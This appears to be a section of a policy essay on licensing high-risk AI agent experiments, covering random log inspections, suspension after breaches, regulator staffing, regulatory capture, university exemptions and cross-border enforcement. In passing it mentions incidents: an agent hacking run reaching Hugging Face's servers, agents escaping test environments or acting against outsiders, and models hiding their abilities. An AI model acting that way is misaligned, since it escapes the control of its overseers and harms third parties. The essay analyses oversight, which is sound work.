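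Inspectors would need access to those records without warning, or the regulator would depend on companies to report their own violations. An inspector would need only to pick a few runs at random each month, compare their network logs with the approved list and ask the company to explain any difference.

A breach would suspend the experiment immediately, and the regulator would then have a week to allow a restart, add conditions or withdraw the licence. Under this rule, the alert on June 27 would have stopped the hacking run almost two weeks before the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Nobody at OpenAI would have had to decide that the alert was serious enough, and the company would have had to explain the breach before restarting.

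The regulator could manage the work only if individual licences were rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 evaluations a week and 1% need an individual licence. If two reviewers each spend three days on every application, the regulator needs 60 person-days of review a week, or 12 full-time staff for that one company. If 10% of evaluations needed a licence, it would need 120 staff. The regulator could reduce this by approving a test environment once and then reviewing only what changes, but a new model is a large change and arrives every few months.

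A licence requirement could also discourage useful tests. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company may skip a risk assessment if doing one creates a duty to report. Similarly, a developer could avoid needing a licence by never testing its model's hacking ability with the filters removed, and then release the model without anyone having measured its dangers. To prevent this, legislators would need to require the dangerous tests before release as well as license them.

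### Whether a licence would protect the largest companies

When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, warned of a regulatory "moat". He argued that young companies cannot easily afford safety staff, monitoring technology and review committees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

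OpenAI's history gives some reason for suspicion. The company opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, and it asked for mandatory monitoring only after it had paid to build its own. It had also warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young firms often could not.

The size of this advantage depends on the kind of cost. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year takes 0.1% of a $5 billion research budget but 10% of a $50 million one. OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs roughly 20% of the computing it covers, so a small company with few experiments pays proportionately less. A legislature worried about shielding large companies from competitors should therefore cut paperwork and committees before it cuts monitoring. Kimura accepts that the safeguards may be necessary even if they help OpenAI.

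Large companies could also capture the regulator by getting it to adopt a weak standard instead of an expensive one. Experts in this field move easily between government and industry. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another contributor has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and a regulator has to hire people who understand the systems. Such moves are still a good reason to publish licensing decisions and let outsiders challenge them, because a standard that a company negotiated in private is much harder to correct.

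### Small firms and universities

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities from the RAISE Act when they carry out academic research. The exemption reduces safety little as long as the law concerns companies that train the largest models, because few universities could afford to train one. The same exemption would be a mistake in a licence for experiments, because an agent that escapes from a university causes the same damage as one that escapes from a company. Robert Morris, for example, was a graduate student when he released his worm.

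Exempting low-risk experiments would be safer than exempting institutions. Most academic work with agents involves weaker models or harmless tasks and would fall below a sensible risk threshold. For the rest, a government could run a secure test environment so that small groups would not have to build their own. Researchers using it would give up some privacy and flexibility, but their applications could be short because the regulator would already know how the environment contains agents.

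### Whether regulators know enough

Fiona Phillips, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* that public institutions lack the technical expertise and inside knowledge to hold developers to account. In the United States, for example, California and Illinois have given this job to their emergency management agencies, and New York has given it to its financial regulator.

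Some of the most useful checks need less expertise than this objection implies. A competent network engineer, for example, could have found the open connection in Anthropic's tests. Telling whether a model is hiding its abilities is far harder, and even the companies can't do it reliably. A regulator without the expertise to judge that can still limit how many agents run and what they can access.

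Better experts would help regulators, but even they make mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute has some of the best experts in any government, and its own test led agents to act against outsiders. A regulator that runs experiments should have to get approval from someone else. New York's method of charging developers for the regulator's costs would help pay for skilled staff, but the legislature should set the charge, so that companies can't use it as leverage.

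### Work that moves elsewhere

The trigger a legislature chooses also affects how easily companies can avoid the law by moving. The EU can enforce a rule about products against a company anywhere, because that company wants European customers. The New York bill covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a company selling there could not avoid the law by training elsewhere. A law triggered by experiments alone would be much easier to avoid, because it would normally apply only where the computers or the researchers are.

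A government could close this gap by making safe experiments a condition of selling products. To sell any advanced model in the EU or the United States, a company would have to show that it ran all its dangerous tests, wherever they took place, under an approved licence or an equivalent one. The condition should apply to the company, not only to the model on sale, because the July research model was never for sale. Inspectors would need cooperation from the country where the tests took place, which might refuse if it wanted to attract the work.

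This would give no leverage over a group that sells nothing. Wiener, who still supports stronger rules, told Mission Local that anyone can already download and change countless models, many of them from overseas. A licence can't do much about a person who runs one of those models in secret, but it would still cover the companies with the most capable agents, whose experiments caused nearly all the known incidents of 2026.
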